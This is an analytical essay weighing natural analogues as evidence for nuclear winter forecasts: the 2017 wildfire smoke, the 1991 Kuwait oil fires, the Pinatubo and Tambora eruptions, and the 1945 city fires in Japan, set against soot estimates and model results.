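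Soot does not break down in this way, so its share of the smoke grows as the organic matter disappears. The 40% reduction in the 2017 fires came from the loss of organic matter, which most forecasts of severe cooling left out. Those forecasts are for soot, so the 2017 fires do not justify shortening a nuclear winter by 40%.

The simulations left out organic matter because modelers expected it to vanish quickly, but the 2017 smoke showed that it can last for months. In that time it could either lengthen or shorten the smoke's stay in the stratosphere. A coating of organic matter helps soot absorb more sunlight, up to twice as much according to the headline of Eos' *Black Carbon from Wildfire Smoke Can Double Warming Effects*, and the extra heating would lift the soot higher. But the coating also makes each particle bigger and heavier, so it falls faster. Harvard SEAS's *Sky-High Smoke* reports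 that researchers who flew through five-day-old smoke in the upper troposphere found large particles that current climate models don't include.

In the University of Colorado's *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019), Toon said the overall effect might be a slightly shorter nuclear winter than models had predicted, but that work was still going on.

### From one plume to a whole war

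The 2017 smoke contained about 0.006 Tg of soot. The usual scenario for a war between India and Pakistan has about 800 times as much, and the one for the United States and Russia has 25,000 times as much. How far we have to extrapolate from the evidence depends on which part of the process is in question.

For the first weeks, the right comparison is with the smoke from a single city. Yu and colleagues put typical estimates at about 0.05 Tg of soot per weapon, roughly eight times the soot from the 2017 fires. The thickness of the smoke was also in a relevant range. Two days after the fires, the smoke covered nearly 800,000 square kilometres, so on average each square metre had above it

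6 × 10^9 g ÷ 8 × 10^11 m² ≈ 0.0075 g of soot.

Five teragrams of soot spread over the whole planet would come to 0.0098 grams per square metre, only slightly more than in 2017. The wildfires are therefore a fair test of whether sunlight can heat such smoke enough to make it rise. They are a poorer test for 150 Tg, which would put about 40 times as much soot above each square metre as there was in 2017. The upper part of a layer that thick would shade the lower part and slow its rise.

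Predicting what the smoke would do over the following years requires a bigger extrapolation from wildfires. A patch of smoke rises because it is warmer than the clean air beside it. Once soot had spread around the globe, little clean air would be left beside it, and its height would depend more on how the heating changed the circulation of the whole stratosphere. Wildfires have been too small to change that circulation as a war might, and their smoke hasn't risen anywhere near the 50 kilometres or more that models predict for soot from cities.

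The lifetimes in the models are plausible for soot that reaches the stratosphere. Air stays there for about three to five years on average, and longer at greater heights. According to the National Academies committee, the version of WACCM that other researchers checked against measurements moves air through many parts of the stratosphere too quickly, so simulations with WACCM may slightly underestimate how long soot would stay.

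Clumping would shorten the time soot stays in the stratosphere, but the wildfires provide little evidence about this effect. Particles collide much more often when there are more of them, so soot from a large war would clump faster than the thin wildfire smoke of 2017 did. The longest lifetimes in the models depend on the particles staying small for much longer than anyone has tracked soot from a fire.

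## The Kuwait oil fires of 1991

In January 1991 several scientists who had developed the nuclear winter theory predicted how the weather would change if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. Iraq did so within weeks, and aircraft measured the smoke that spring. Soot made up 15 to 20% of it, compared with about 2% of the wildfire smoke that rose to 23 kilometres in 2017. The aircraft found no Kuwaiti smoke above 6 kilometres.

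### What the forecasters expected

Early that month, a conference in London discussed the threat of sabotage. Kuwait had pumped a little over 2 million barrels of oil a day before the Iraqi invasion, but Abdullah Toukan, science adviser to the King of Jordan, thought as many as 10 million a day could burn. According to Nature's *Oil-well climate catastrophe?* (1991), Crutzen used Toukan's figure to calculate roughly that soot would cover half the Northern Hemisphere within 100 days and could cool the ground beneath it by 5 to 10°C. Crutzen said he could not vouch for the figure, and the forecast also depended on soot reaching the stratosphere. Time's *The Deadly Plumes of War* quoted him as warning of "a nuclear-winter-like situation".

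Turco's published figures varied. *Soot from Kuwaiti oil fires to hit North America in two weeks* (Da Silva, 1991) reported his estimate that a month of burning could put 3 million tonnes of smoke into the upper atmosphere. *Will sabotage cancel springtime*, a magazine article from the same weeks, gave 1.5 million tons in the air after 12 to 25 weeks, which would form a cloud half the size of the continental United States, block 20% of the sunlight and cool the ground by about 2°C. Birks expected serious effects only if 300 to 500 wells burned for months. In that case, he told Roylance (1991), in *Scientists fear crop damage from oil fire*, the fires would produce a million tonnes of soot in a month, and temperatures could fall below freezing wherever the clouds lingered for several days.

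Sagan reached the largest audience. On ABC's *Nightline* on 22 January, he compared the likely effects to those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which led to a "year without a summer". He expected massive crop failures in South Asia and perhaps in much of the Northern Hemisphere. Eight days later, in a more careful Los Angeles Times article, *A Weapon Beyond Control*, he wrote that smoke might cover 20 to 40% of the hemisphere and that a single night of frost could destroy the Asian rice crop. But he also wrote that nobody could be certain of such cooling, and that the smoke would not rise as high as Tambora's haze or high enough to harm the ozone layer. He still thought the danger to the food of hundreds of millions of people was likely enough to affect war plans. The article does not mention nuclear winter, although the Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992)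 later described it as a forecast that the fires could demonstrate the theory.

Other scientists expected much less. In a report for the Pentagon that January, Richard Small of Pacific-Sierra Research, a Los Angeles consulting firm, calculated that Kuwait's producing wells would give off 15,000 tons of smoke a day, which would rise no more than a kilometre. Burning refineries would add 90,000 tons that might reach three kilometres. He expected the smoke to dim sunlight by perhaps 5% and fall out as greasy rain. But he cautioned in the Los Angeles Times' *Kuwait Oil Fires* that there was no comparable event to learn from. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* reported that Michael MacCracken's group at Lawrence Livermore predicted a cloud about as bad as the air at Los Angeles airport on a bad day.

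Two more detailed studies came out while the wells were burning. *Environmental effects from burning oil wells in Kuwait* (Browning, Allam and Ballard, 1991) gave the British Meteorological Office's forecast, which used satellite images of the actual smoke. *Climate response to smoke from the burning oil wells in Kuwait* (Bakan, 1991) gave a German team's results from a global model of the atmosphere and ocean. Neither predicted that the fires would disrupt the Asian monsoon, although a British report in January had said they might reduce its rainfall in places.

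| Forecast | Height of the smoke | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Crutzen | Stratosphere | 5–10°C colder under a cloud over half the hemisphere |
| Turco | Upper troposphere | About 2°C colder under the cloud |
| Sagan | Below the ozone layer | Frost and failed harvests in South Asia, perhaps further |
| Small | 1 km from wells, 3 km from refineries | About 5% less sunlight, slight regional cooling |
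| Browning and colleagues | Lowest few kilometres | About 10°C colder by day within 200 km |
| Bakan | Calculated by the model | 4°C colder in the Gulf region, no clear change elsewhere |

The oil industry made the opposite mistake to Toukan's and underestimated the fires. In the Los Angeles Times' *'Nuclear Winter' Fears Unfounded*, an engineer who specialised in blowouts put the worst case at 1 to 2 million barrels a day, but more than twice that amount burned.

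### What the aircraft measured

The retreating Iraqi army damaged or destroyed 749 wells, storage tanks and refineries and set 610 of them alight, mostly in late February. *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (Hobbs and Radke, 1992) provides the fullest measurements, taken from two research aircraft between 16 May and 12 June 1991. Hobbs and Radke measured the total flow of carbon through the plume and calculated that the fires burned about 4.6 ± 1.2 million barrels of oil a day. The fires released about 12,000 tonnes of particles a day, including 3,400 tonnes of soot.

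The separate plumes merged into one about 40 kilometres wide. At 100 kilometres from the fires, its optical depth was 2 to 3, and its thickest parts let through only a tenth of the sunlight. The smoke absorbed 75 to 80% and scattered the rest. The aircraft followed it for up to 1,600 kilometres and 48 hours. It stayed below about 6 kilometres, and the stratosphere in that region begins at about 13 kilometres.

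A British team that flew through the smoke in March had reported 17,500 tonnes of soot a day, five times as much. Hobbs and Radke explained that the British team had measured the volume of all the particles and counted it all as soot, although about 40% of the mass was salt and sulphate. Firefighters had also put out about a fifth of the fires between the two sets of flights. The lower figure is better because the American team could distinguish soot from other particles.

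### Why the smoke had so little effect on the world

Hobbs and Radke gave four reasons for the negligible global effect.

**The fires made less soot than expected.** Ferek, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Chemical composition of emissions from the Kuwait oil fires*, found that the oil burned efficiently, with about 96% of its carbon turning into carbon dioxide. In the merged plumes, soot came to only 0.3 to 0.6% of the fuel. Birks's forecast implied far more. At about 0.136 tonnes a barrel, his 2 million barrels a day would be about 8 million tonnes of oil in a month, and 12% of that would have to become soot to produce a million tonnes.

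**The smoke was paler than expected.** Salt water had come up the wells with the oil, and salt particles scatter light. Some plumes were white and contained more than 80% salt and about 4% soot, while burning pools of oil produced smoke with up to 48% soot. The merged plume had a single-scattering albedo of 0.5 to 0.6, meaning that its particles scattered 50 to 60% of the light they intercepted and absorbed the rest.

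The Kuwaiti smoke was pale for oil smoke but, if anything, slightly blacker than Turco and colleagues had assumed in 1990 for the mixed smoke of burning cities, which they gave an albedo of 0.6 to 0.65. Its colour therefore helps explain why the Kuwait forecasts failed, but it is no reason to expect a nuclear war to produce paler smoke than Turco's team had assumed.

The smoke stayed low because the fires were too weak to push it through the stable layers of air over the region. Sunlight heated it at a rate of about 25°C a day around noon, and it rose somewhat, but too slowly to reach the stratosphere. Smoke at 4 kilometres would have had to climb another 9 kilometres to get there. Rising smoke loses about 4°C of its extra warmth per kilometre, so the climb would have required roughly 36°C of heating. Averaged over day and night, the heating rate was probably about a third of the noon rate,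 so the climb would have taken at least four days, and the smoke would have had to stay together throughout.

The smoke plume broke up. Herring (1994), in *Radiative properties, dynamics, and chemical evolution of the smoke*, calculated that heating of up to 90°C a day stirred the upper part of the plume and mixed it with clean air. Winds that changed with height pulled the rest apart. The heated region was also too broad to rise quickly as a whole, probably because air had to flow in from the edges to replace it. In the computer simulations in *Regional Simulations of Stratospheric Lofting of Smoke Plumes from Urban Fires*, dense layers of smoke rose by up to a few kilometres a day. The rise depended on the size of the plume and how much light it absorbed, and the simulations could explain the behaviour of the Kuwaiti smoke.

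**Rain could remove the smoke quickly.** Most of the particles readily gathered cloud droplets, partly because of the plume's salt and unusual chemistry, although forecasters had expected oily soot to repel water. Randy Cofer of NASA told Discover (1992) that even a 1% coating of another substance can determine how a particle behaves in water. Hobbs and Radke inferred from the particles and the plume's height that the smoke should have stayed in the air for only days on average, but they did not measure this directly.

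The last two reasons matter most for Turco's forecast. At 12,000 tonnes a day, the fires would release 1 to 2.1 million tonnes of smoke in 12 to 25 weeks, close to the 1.5 million tons he expected to be in the air by then. He was therefore roughly right about how much smoke the fires would produce, but wrong to assume that it would accumulate.

The smoke's failure to rise is also stronger evidence because of the season. Stephen Schneider had said before the fires that winter sunlight was too weak to lift the smoke into the stratosphere, but that spring sunlight might. Hobbs and Radke flew in the weeks before midsummer, when the sun was nearly at its strongest, and the smoke still stayed low.

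### The cold in the Gulf

The forecasts of darkness and cold were fairly accurate under the plume. Bahrain, about 400 kilometres from Kuwait, had its coldest May in 35 years, about 4°C below normal. Discover reported that temperatures in Kuwait were sometimes about 11°C below normal. Both figures are close to what the German and British teams had calculated. Hobbs and Radke called the result a "small-scale imitation of the nuclear winter scenario".

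The plume 100 kilometres from the fires dimmed the sun at least as much as 150 Tg of soot spread around the world would, by the simple calculation given earlier. But the cooling was much smaller than the 20 to 30°C in simulations of a war that produces that much soot. A likely reason is that the plume was narrow and kept shifting, so warm air from outside could replace the chilled air beneath it. Much less warm air would be available under a worldwide layer of soot. Westphal and Toon (1991), in *The short-term temperature response to smoke from oil fires*, simulated a single day and night under a similar raised plume and found ground temperature changes ranging from a 1°C rise to a 6°C fall. Gulf temperatures therefore confirm that thick smoke cools the ground, but they are a poor guide to how cold a continent would become after years of it.

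The monsoon did not fail, and Thomas Sullivan, a Livermore meteorologist, suspected that the smoke had strengthened it by seeding clouds. In his simulation, smoke reached parts of India that had heavy rain and was over Bangladesh when a cyclone killed 140,000 people there in late April. This overlap is weak evidence that the smoke caused the rain or the cyclone, and Sullivan said only that the matter deserved more study.

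Some researchers reported traces of smoke much further away, over Hawaii and Wyoming, and *Space View of the 1991 Gulf War Kuwaiti Oil Fires* (Torres, Bhartia and Larko, 2014) uses satellite records to follow the smoke across the Sahara to the North Atlantic. Hobbs and Radke thought the amounts that reached Hawaii and Wyoming were too small to affect the climate. Nobody could have checked this from global temperatures alone, because Mount Pinatubo erupted that June and an El Niño followed.

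### How small the experiment was

The amount of soot in the air at any one time is the daily output multiplied by the number of days it lasts. With a lifetime of five days, that gives:

3,400 tonnes/day × 5 days = 17,000 tonnes, or about 0.017 Tg.

The usual scenario for a war between India and Pakistan puts 5 Tg of soot in the air, roughly 300 times as much as the Kuwait fires had there at any one time. If the Kuwait soot stayed up for ten days instead of five, the war would still produce 150 times as much. Even with the British soot estimate, which was probably much too high, the ratio would be more than 50.

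The gap widens when time is included. Firefighters put out the last fire on 6 November, about 0.7 years after most of the fires began. Multiplying the amount of soot aloft by the years it stays there gives a rough measure of the total disturbance, in teragram-years:

| | Soot aloft | Duration | Teragram-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait fires | 0.017 Tg, replaced daily | 0.7 years | 0.012 |
| Los Alamos simulation, after early rain | about 0.8 Tg | e-folding time of 4.2 years | about 3.4 |
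| Simulation by Mills and colleagues, after early rain | 3.6 Tg | e-folding time of 8.7 years | about 31 |

The Kuwait figure is slightly too high because the number of fires fell during the year. The total for Mills and colleagues is about 2,600 times larger, and even the Los Alamos simulation has almost 300 times as much. Under either model, 0.017 Tg of soot in the lower atmosphere would be expected to cause no measurable global cooling, so the absence of a global effect in 1991 gives no reason to prefer one model to the other.

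### What the failed forecast refutes

*Saddam Hussein's Climate Experiment*, a 2018 article on the conservative website American Thinker, made the much stronger claim that the fires had falsified the 1983 TTAPS scenario. It also quoted Sagan's later admission that "not much smoke reached stratospheric altitudes and Asia was spared".

Turco replied in Discover that comparisons with nuclear winter were "irrelevant", because the oil fires would make less than 1% as much smoke as a full-scale nuclear war. The arithmetic supports his point about scale. The critics' argument is also flawed, because the TTAPS team had fixed the height of the smoke in their calculation, so the failure of smoke to rise in 1991 can't refute it.

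But Turco's reply does not excuse the failed forecast. He had made it using the methods of the nuclear winter studies, with smaller amounts of smoke, and Crutzen had himself invited the comparison. If the smoke had risen and cooled Asia, supporters of the theory could reasonably have counted that as evidence for it. The failure must therefore count against the two shared assumptions that the fires could test.

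The nuclear winter calculations of 1990 assumed that 3 to 10% of burned petroleum would become soot, with an average of 6%. Hobbs and Radke measured 0.3 to 0.6% in the merged plumes of the Kuwait fires. They thought oil fires in a nuclear war would be more like burning pools than burning wells. Two pool fires in Kuwait gave 1.6 and 2.8%, still less than half the assumed average.

Toon and colleagues still used the higher figure, 6%, in their 2007 estimate for India and Pakistan. Replacing it with 2.2%, the average of the two pool fires, would reduce the soot from each kilogram of their mixed city fuel from 20.5 to 16.7 grams, and a total of 5 Tg to about 4 Tg. The correction is modest because petroleum makes up only a tenth of the fuel in their estimate. The uncertainty about how much else would burn is much larger.

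The other assumption was that sunlight would lift dark smoke from the lower troposphere before it could disperse. In one 1980s simulation, 170 Tg of smoke released in July at heights of 2 to 5 kilometres rose above the rain. The Kuwait smoke was at similar heights under similar sunlight but did not do so. A cloud covering a continent might hold together longer than a plume 40 kilometres wide, so the fires don't rule out such a rise in a large war, but they do show that black smoke and strong sunlight are not enough by themselves. The wildfire smoke of 2017 had a much smaller share of soot but climbed from a starting height of 12 kilometres. Together, the two cases suggest that the starting height matters more than how black the smoke is.

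The starting height of smoke in a nuclear war would depend on the fires, and in this respect the Kuwait fires were a poor model for a burning city. A barrel of oil releases about 6.1 billion joules, so burning 4.6 million barrels a day produces about 325 gigawatts of heat. The Hiroshima firestorm, at 20 kilowatts per square metre over 13 square kilometres, produced about 260 gigawatts. The Kuwait fires together were therefore roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima firestorm, but their heat was divided among several hundred separate fires across fields tens of kilometres apart. If 610 were burning, each produced about half a gigawatt on average, around one five-hundredth of the firestorm's heat. The desert air also held little moisture to help the smoke climb.

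The fires therefore can't show whether smoke from a burning city would rise to 5 kilometres or 12. They also can't show whether soot would stay in the stratosphere for one year or nine, because Hobbs and Radke found no smoke near it.

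## Volcanic eruptions as evidence

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines began to erupt on 12 June 1991. Three days later it sent gas and ash 35 kilometres up, about twice the height at which the stratosphere begins there. Unlike the Kuwait fires, the eruption tested how particles in the stratosphere affect the climate. Its haze spread around the world, dimmed the sun and cooled the surface by roughly as much as climate modellers had forecast.

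### Pinatubo's haze

A volcano cools the climate mainly through its sulphur dioxide, because most of the ash soon falls out. In *The Atmospheric Impact of the 1991 Mount Pinatubo Eruption*, Self, Zhao and colleagues averaged estimates of 13.5 to 20 Tg from three satellite instruments to get about 17 Tg of the gas. Some of it disappeared before it could form haze. They calculated that the haze they observed needed only 13 Tg, and *Conditional pathways-based climate attribution* (2024) puts the amount that stayed in the stratosphere at about 10 Tg.

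Within a month, about half of the gas had turned into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid and water. The haze circled the Earth in three weeks and covered 42% of its surface after two months and almost all of it after a year. Its optical depth reached 0.4 in places, and the worldwide average peaked at about 0.15 in early 1992.

The direct beam of the sun weakened by 25 to 30% at widely scattered stations, but most of the missing light still reached the ground as white light from the rest of the sky. The planet's net loss of energy peaked at only about 4 watts per square metre, equal to 2.5% of the sunlight that normally reaches the surface.

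That was enough to cool the Northern Hemisphere by 0.5 to 0.6°C in 1992, when the United States had its third-coldest summer in 77 years. But the winters were unusually warm over much of Eurasia. Self and colleagues describe mild northern winters as a normal response to volcanic haze. This makes the warm first winter in Scandinavia in Coupe and colleagues' 150 Tg simulation seem less likely to be an artifact of their model.

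By the end of 1993 the haze was down to about a tenth of its peak thickness.

### A forecast made in advance

James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, used the Pinatubo eruption to test a model he had already used to predict global warming. In January 1992, Hansen, Lacis and colleagues forecast strong cooling, about half a degree, that would begin late in 1991 and peak late in 1992, although an El Niño might delay the coldest point into 1993 (*Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption*). They expected record warmth to return in the later 1990s. Before the result was known, Hansen called the eruption "an acid test" of his ability to simulate the climate (*`Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie*, The Christian Science Monitor).

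The temperatures reported at the end of 1992 matched the forecast, according to *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a news article in the journal Science. Combined land and sea measurements showed that the greatest cooling was 0.5°C, in September to November 1992. The warmth also returned when forecast, and 1998 became the hottest year measured up to then.

Sato, Ruedy and colleagues (1996), in *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation*, a paper led by Hansen, went through the errors:

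| | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | About 0.5°C colder | Slightly less cooling than forecast |
| Northern winters of 1992 and 1993 | Cold | About 0.4°C warmer than forecast |
| Stratosphere | A few degrees warmer, briefly | A few degrees warmer, for much longer |

They traced the error in the forecast for the stratosphere to droplet size. The forecasters had assumed that the droplets would shrink within six months, as they had at one measuring site after an earlier eruption. But Pinatubo's droplets grew for about a year, and large droplets absorb more of the heat rising from the Earth. Forecasts of nuclear winter depend on a similar assumption about the size of soot particles.

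Hansen's team estimated the thickness of Pinatubo's haze from early observations and fed that into the model, much as nuclear winter modellers feed in 5 or 150 Tg of soot. The model's success therefore supports only the step from a known haze to a colder surface, not predictions of how much haze an eruption will make. Robock's team later used ModelE, a descendant of Hansen's model, so the test is relevant to their work, although the 1992 version had only one or two layers in the stratosphere and a much cruder ocean.

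### Agung, El Chichón and the average eruption

Pinatubo is only one eruption, so it helps to compare it with two others from the 20th century that were close to it in size. Agung, in Bali, erupted in 1963 and El Chichón, in Mexico, in 1982. Each produced a worldwide optical depth of nearly 0.1, about two-thirds of Pinatubo's. Thermometers clearly recorded cooling after Agung. El Chichón released 7 to 8 Tg of sulphur dioxide, and researchers estimated that it caused about 0.3°C of cooling, but a strong El Niño hid much of it.

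The size of an eruption is a poor guide to its effect on the climate. Agung and El Chichón each threw out about a tenth as much molten rock as Pinatubo. In 1912, Katmai, in Alaska, threw out more than twice as much as Pinatubo but had no widespread effect, probably because it released less sulphur and its haze stayed in the north. Latitude should matter for smoke as well. The National Academies committee expects smoke to leave the stratosphere sooner if it enters at high latitudes, where air sinks, than in the tropics.

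Sato and colleagues averaged the temperature records after these three eruptions and two others, Krakatau in 1883 and Santa María in 1902. The cooling peaked at 0.25 ± 0.1°C, while models typically gave about 0.5°C for eruptions of this size. The models may have made the ocean respond too quickly, or the haze may have blocked less energy than researchers assumed. *Earth's Energy Imbalance and Implications* (2011) notes that a weaker dimming effect would bring simulations closer to the measured temperatures, but it keeps the usual value for lack of further evidence. Climate models have tended to predict too much cooling after eruptions, and critics of the severe forecasts could fairly point this out. But the error is at most a factor of about two, and it was much smaller for Pinatubo, the eruption with the best data.

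### Tambora and the harvests of 1816

No eruption of the 20th century was large enough to cause a widespread food crisis, so the best example is from the 19th. Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, erupted in April 1815. Sagan cited this eruption in his warning about Kuwait. It ejected about ten times as much molten rock as Pinatubo and probably made five to ten times as much haze. The optical depth in northern latitudes was above 1 six months after the eruption, according to later estimates.

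In the "year without a summer" that followed, killing frosts hit the north-eastern United States on 10 June, 9 July and 21 August 1816, so crops had at most six weeks between frosts. Europe was cold and wet, and harvests failed widely there and in India.

The consequences varied by place. India had a famine, which some historians have suggested helped cholera spread. People also starved in eastern Switzerland, in Ireland and in Yunnan, in south-western China. In New England the maize failed and prices rose, but there was no mass starvation, and many farming families moved west. Without railways, a district that lost its grain often could not bring in more, even when other regions had some to sell.

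The average cooling was surprisingly small, at roughly 0.5°C across about 50 weather stations in the Northern Hemisphere. That is not much more than the usual year-to-year variation. Some regions hardly cooled and others warmed. Pinatubo produced about the same average cooling without a food crisis on that scale. A global average is therefore a poor guide to hunger, because a region's harvest can depend on temperatures on a few nights, and hunger also depends on whether food can reach the region.

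Tambora is also a reason for caution about scaling up. If cooling rose in proportion to the amount of haze, the eruption should have cooled the planet by 2.5 to 5°C, which is more than the records show. Part of the difference may come from the data, since there were few weather stations and the estimates of haze are indirect. Physics may also explain some of it, because droplets in a thick haze grow larger, block less light per gram and fall sooner.

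Participants at the Stockholm workshop that Pugwash helped to organise in June 2026 still discussed past eruptions as a guide to how a nuclear war could damage harvests. Tambora supports the claim that a sudden cold summer can starve people far from its cause. It is much weaker evidence about several such summers in a row, and the world's population kept growing after the eruption.

### Where soot would behave differently

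Eruptions provide evidence about only part of the chain from a nuclear war to a famine:

| Step | Evidence from eruptions |
|---|---|
| Burning cities produce a given amount of soot | None |
| The smoke rises to the stratosphere without being rained out | None |
| Particles there spread around the world | Strong, especially for the tropics |
| Particles stay up for years | Good for one to two years, none for longer |
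| The dimming cools the surface | Strong for a loss of a few percent of sunlight |
| Cold summers ruin harvests | Good, mainly from 1816 |

Los Alamos disagrees with Robock and Toon about the two steps that have no evidence. An eruption of Pinatubo's size drives its gas far above the height where rain forms, and most of the particles form only after the gas has arrived. Smoke from a city has to rise that far as particles, with much less energy behind it.

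Weight for weight, soot in the stratosphere would also darken the ground far more than sulphate does. *Atmospheric constituents and surface-level UVB* (2016) cites single-scattering albedos of 0.96 to 0.99 for sulphate, while the Kuwaiti smoke had one of 0.5 to 0.6. From a set of simulations, the National Academies committee calculated that each teragram of soot, up to about 5 Tg, takes 2.7 watts from each square metre of the surface. Pinatubo's haze weighed about 20 Tg when it was spread worldwide and took about 4 watts:

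2.7 W/m² per Tg ÷ (4 W/m² ÷ 20 Tg) ≈ 13.

On these figures, about 1.5 Tg of soot would match Pinatubo.

The absorbed light also heats the stratosphere. Pinatubo warmed the lower stratosphere by 2 to 3°C, while some simulations of a regional nuclear war warm parts of the stratosphere by up to 80°C. This heating helps explain why soot has an e-folding time of 8.7 years in the simulation by Mills and colleagues, compared with one to two years for volcanic haze. Observations of eruptions can confirm that a model moves air through the stratosphere at the right speed, but they can't confirm that soot would change that speed.

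If the 3.6 Tg of soot that survived the early rain in the simulation by Mills and colleagues had cleared as fast as volcanic haze, with an e-folding time of two years, the total disturbance would have been about 7 teragram-years instead of 31. Models also disagree about how long soot lasts, and for the same 5 Tg the Livermore model gives an e-folding time of only two to three years. The evidence from eruptions therefore comes close to supporting a forecast of a few cold years after a regional war, but no eruption has tested the behaviour that a forecast of decades depends on.

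Eruptions are an even weaker analogy for nuclear war's effects on rivers and lakes. According to the National Academies committee, researchers who assess those effects on freshwater life rely mainly on past eruptions, although a war would also contaminate the water and could disrupt rainfall far more than an eruption.

### Beyond the tested range

Most simulated wars dim the sun much more than Pinatubo did. For a war between India and Pakistan with 250 weapons, Toon, Bardeen and colleagues calculated that 16 to 36 teragrams (Tg) of soot would cut sunlight at the surface by 20 to 35%. The Los Alamos figure below is 2.7 watts per Tg multiplied by the 0.8 Tg of soot left after early rain.

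| | Loss of sunlight at the surface | Multiple of Pinatubo | Global cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinatubo | 2.5% | 1 | about 0.5°C |
| Los Alamos, about 0.8 Tg | 1.4% | 0.5 | slight |
| Mills and colleagues, 5 Tg | 8% | 3 | 1.6°C |
| Toon and colleagues, 16–36 Tg | 20–35% | 8–14 | 2–5°C |
| Robock and colleagues, 150 Tg | about 60% | 25 | 7–8°C |

The multiples are rough, because researchers measured or calculated the losses of sunlight in different ways, but they allow a simple check on the models. If Pinatubo's dimming produced half a degree of cooling, scaling in proportion gives about 1.6°C for the 5 Tg case and 12°C for 150 Tg. Using the average cooling from the five eruptions, adjusted to a haze as thick as Pinatubo's, gives about 1°C and 8°C. The simulated cooling is within or just below these ranges, so the models behind the severe forecasts are not unusually sensitive to a loss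 of sunlight.

This check cannot confirm the forecasts, because it has two errors in opposite directions. Pinatubo's haze thinned before the oceans had time to cool fully, so a longer-lasting layer should cool the surface more for the same dimming. But a hot layer of soot would warm the ground by radiating some of its heat downward, which volcanic haze does much less.

The National Academies committee warns that the largest wars would disturb the climate so much that we can't assume from recent history that its response would be proportional. Its clearest example is snow. Once the air is cold enough for rain to turn to snow, the white ground reflects more sunlight and cools further. After 150 Tg of soot, a country could get that cold in the middle of its growing season. Pinatubo came nowhere near causing this, and much larger eruptions, such as Toba about 74,000 years ago, happened long before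 anyone could measure the temperature.

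## Wartime city fires, forest fires and nuclear tests as evidence

Wars provide evidence about soot from burning cities, which volcanoes do not. In 1945 American bombers burned 69 Japanese cities in about six months, two of them with nuclear weapons. Over the next few decades governments exploded hundreds more nuclear weapons in the open air. No visible nuclear winter followed either the bombing or the tests. The bombing is a real test of the theory because the fires were large, but a weak one because the climate records are poor. The weapons tests provide almost no evidence about soot because they burned very little.

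### The soot from 69 cities

Robock and Zambri looked for cooling from the wartime fires in *Did Smoke From City Fires in World War II Cause Global Cooling?* (2018). They started from the burned area, which historians know fairly well. Between 3 February and 9 August 1945, air raids on Japan burned 461 square kilometres, including more than half of Tokyo, Yokohama and Kobe. Hiroshima and Nagasaki produced less than 5% of the smoke.

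For the rest they used Toon and colleagues' method. They assumed that each kilogram of fuel produced 16 grams of soot and that rain removed 20% of it. They also guessed that only half of the remainder reached the stratosphere, because the raids were at night and some were in spring, when weaker sunlight lifts smoke less. They estimated about 0.5 Tg of soot, a figure they called "extremely uncertain".

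The paper gives a fuel load of 1.6 kilograms per square metre, but this must be a misprint, because it would produce only 0.005 Tg. The total fits 160 kilograms, the load that Toon and colleagues had assumed for Hiroshima:

4.61 × 10^8 m² × 160 kg/m² × 0.016 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 4.7 × 10^8 kg, or about 0.5 Tg.

With the much lower Hiroshima estimate of 39 kilograms, the total would be only about 0.1 Tg.

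Germany added less soot. Bombing destroyed about 205 square kilometres there over the whole war, much of it with high explosives rather than fire. Robock and Zambri estimated 0.1 Tg of soot from Germany in 1944 and 0.05 Tg in 1945.

### The search for dimming and cooling

During the Second World War, the Smithsonian Institution measured sunlight from one mountaintop in Chile and one in California. The readings averaged 1,358.4 watts per square metre in 1940–43, 1,357.0 in 1944 and 1,356.4 in 1945. Factory smoke might explain the drop in 1944, but the air should have become clearer in 1945, because American industrial output fell by a third by the end of that year and bombing had crippled German and Japanese industry. Robock and Zambri suggested that soot in the stratosphere may have caused the dimming in 1945.

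This evidence is weak. More than two-thirds of the drop had already happened in 1944, before the fires in Japan. The same instruments recorded swings of 10 watts over the solar cycle, although modern satellites show that the sun's output varies by only about 1.6 watts.

Even if the readings were accurate, they imply less soot than Robock and Zambri calculated. The 0.5 Tg they estimated should have removed about 1 watt per square metre, averaged over the whole Earth. The lowest readings correspond to a loss of about half a watt, which in proportion would mean about 0.25 Tg. Robock and Zambri concluded that their estimate was probably too large.

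Temperature was harder to use. To avoid showing lights on deck at night, wartime sailors carried buckets of seawater indoors before measuring its temperature, and the water warmed up. Ships changed their methods and routes after the war, and the recorded sea temperature dropped by about 0.3°C from 1945 to 1946, although the sea itself had not cooled by that much. Robock and Zambri therefore used only measurements over land.

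In a simulation, 5 Tg of soot cooled the planet by about 1°C after a year, so the 0.5 to 1 Tg estimated for the wartime city fires would be expected to cool it by 0.1 to 0.2°C. Land records show a similar drop in average temperature in 1945, about 0.1°C worldwide and 0.2°C in the Northern Hemisphere. But the cold came at the start of the year, before the fires could have put any smoke in the stratosphere.

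In 24 climate models run without wartime smoke, the standard deviation of the yearly temperature, a measure of its ordinary scatter, was about 0.12°C. A cooling of 0.1°C could therefore happen by chance, so nobody could confidently identify one caused by smoke.

### Whether the missing cooling counts against 5 Tg

The blog McCabism (2019) objected that supporters of the theory now had to claim both that 5 Tg of soot would cause a nuclear winter and that a tenth as much had no detectable effect. These claims are compatible, because a tenth of the soot should cause about a tenth of the cooling.

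The blog's second, stronger objection is that Robock and Zambri gave no error range for their estimate of 0.5 Tg of soot. If the errors in the five factors are independent, the total relative error is roughly the square root of the sum of their squares, so an error of about 90% in each gives 200% overall. McCabism calculated that the true figure could then be around 300% higher than the estimate, or about 2 Tg. If that much soot had reached the stratosphere without cooling the Earth, it would cast doubt on the forecast for a war between India and Pakistan.

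Robock and Zambri should have given a range, but the sunlight readings make 2 Tg unlikely. That much soot should have removed about 3.6 watts per square metre averaged over the Earth, which corresponds to a drop of about 20 at the mountaintops. The measured drop was about 3. The instruments were poor, but an error big enough to explain the difference would have been twice the biggest swing they recorded over the solar cycle. It is more likely that little soot reached the stratosphere than that a lot did and had no effect.

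That still leaves a problem for the 5 Tg estimate, because the area burned in Japan was not small compared with the area in the India–Pakistan scenario:

| | Japan, 1945 | 100 bombs on India and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Area burned | 461 km² | 1,300 km² |
| Fuel per square metre | 160 kg | about 315 kg |
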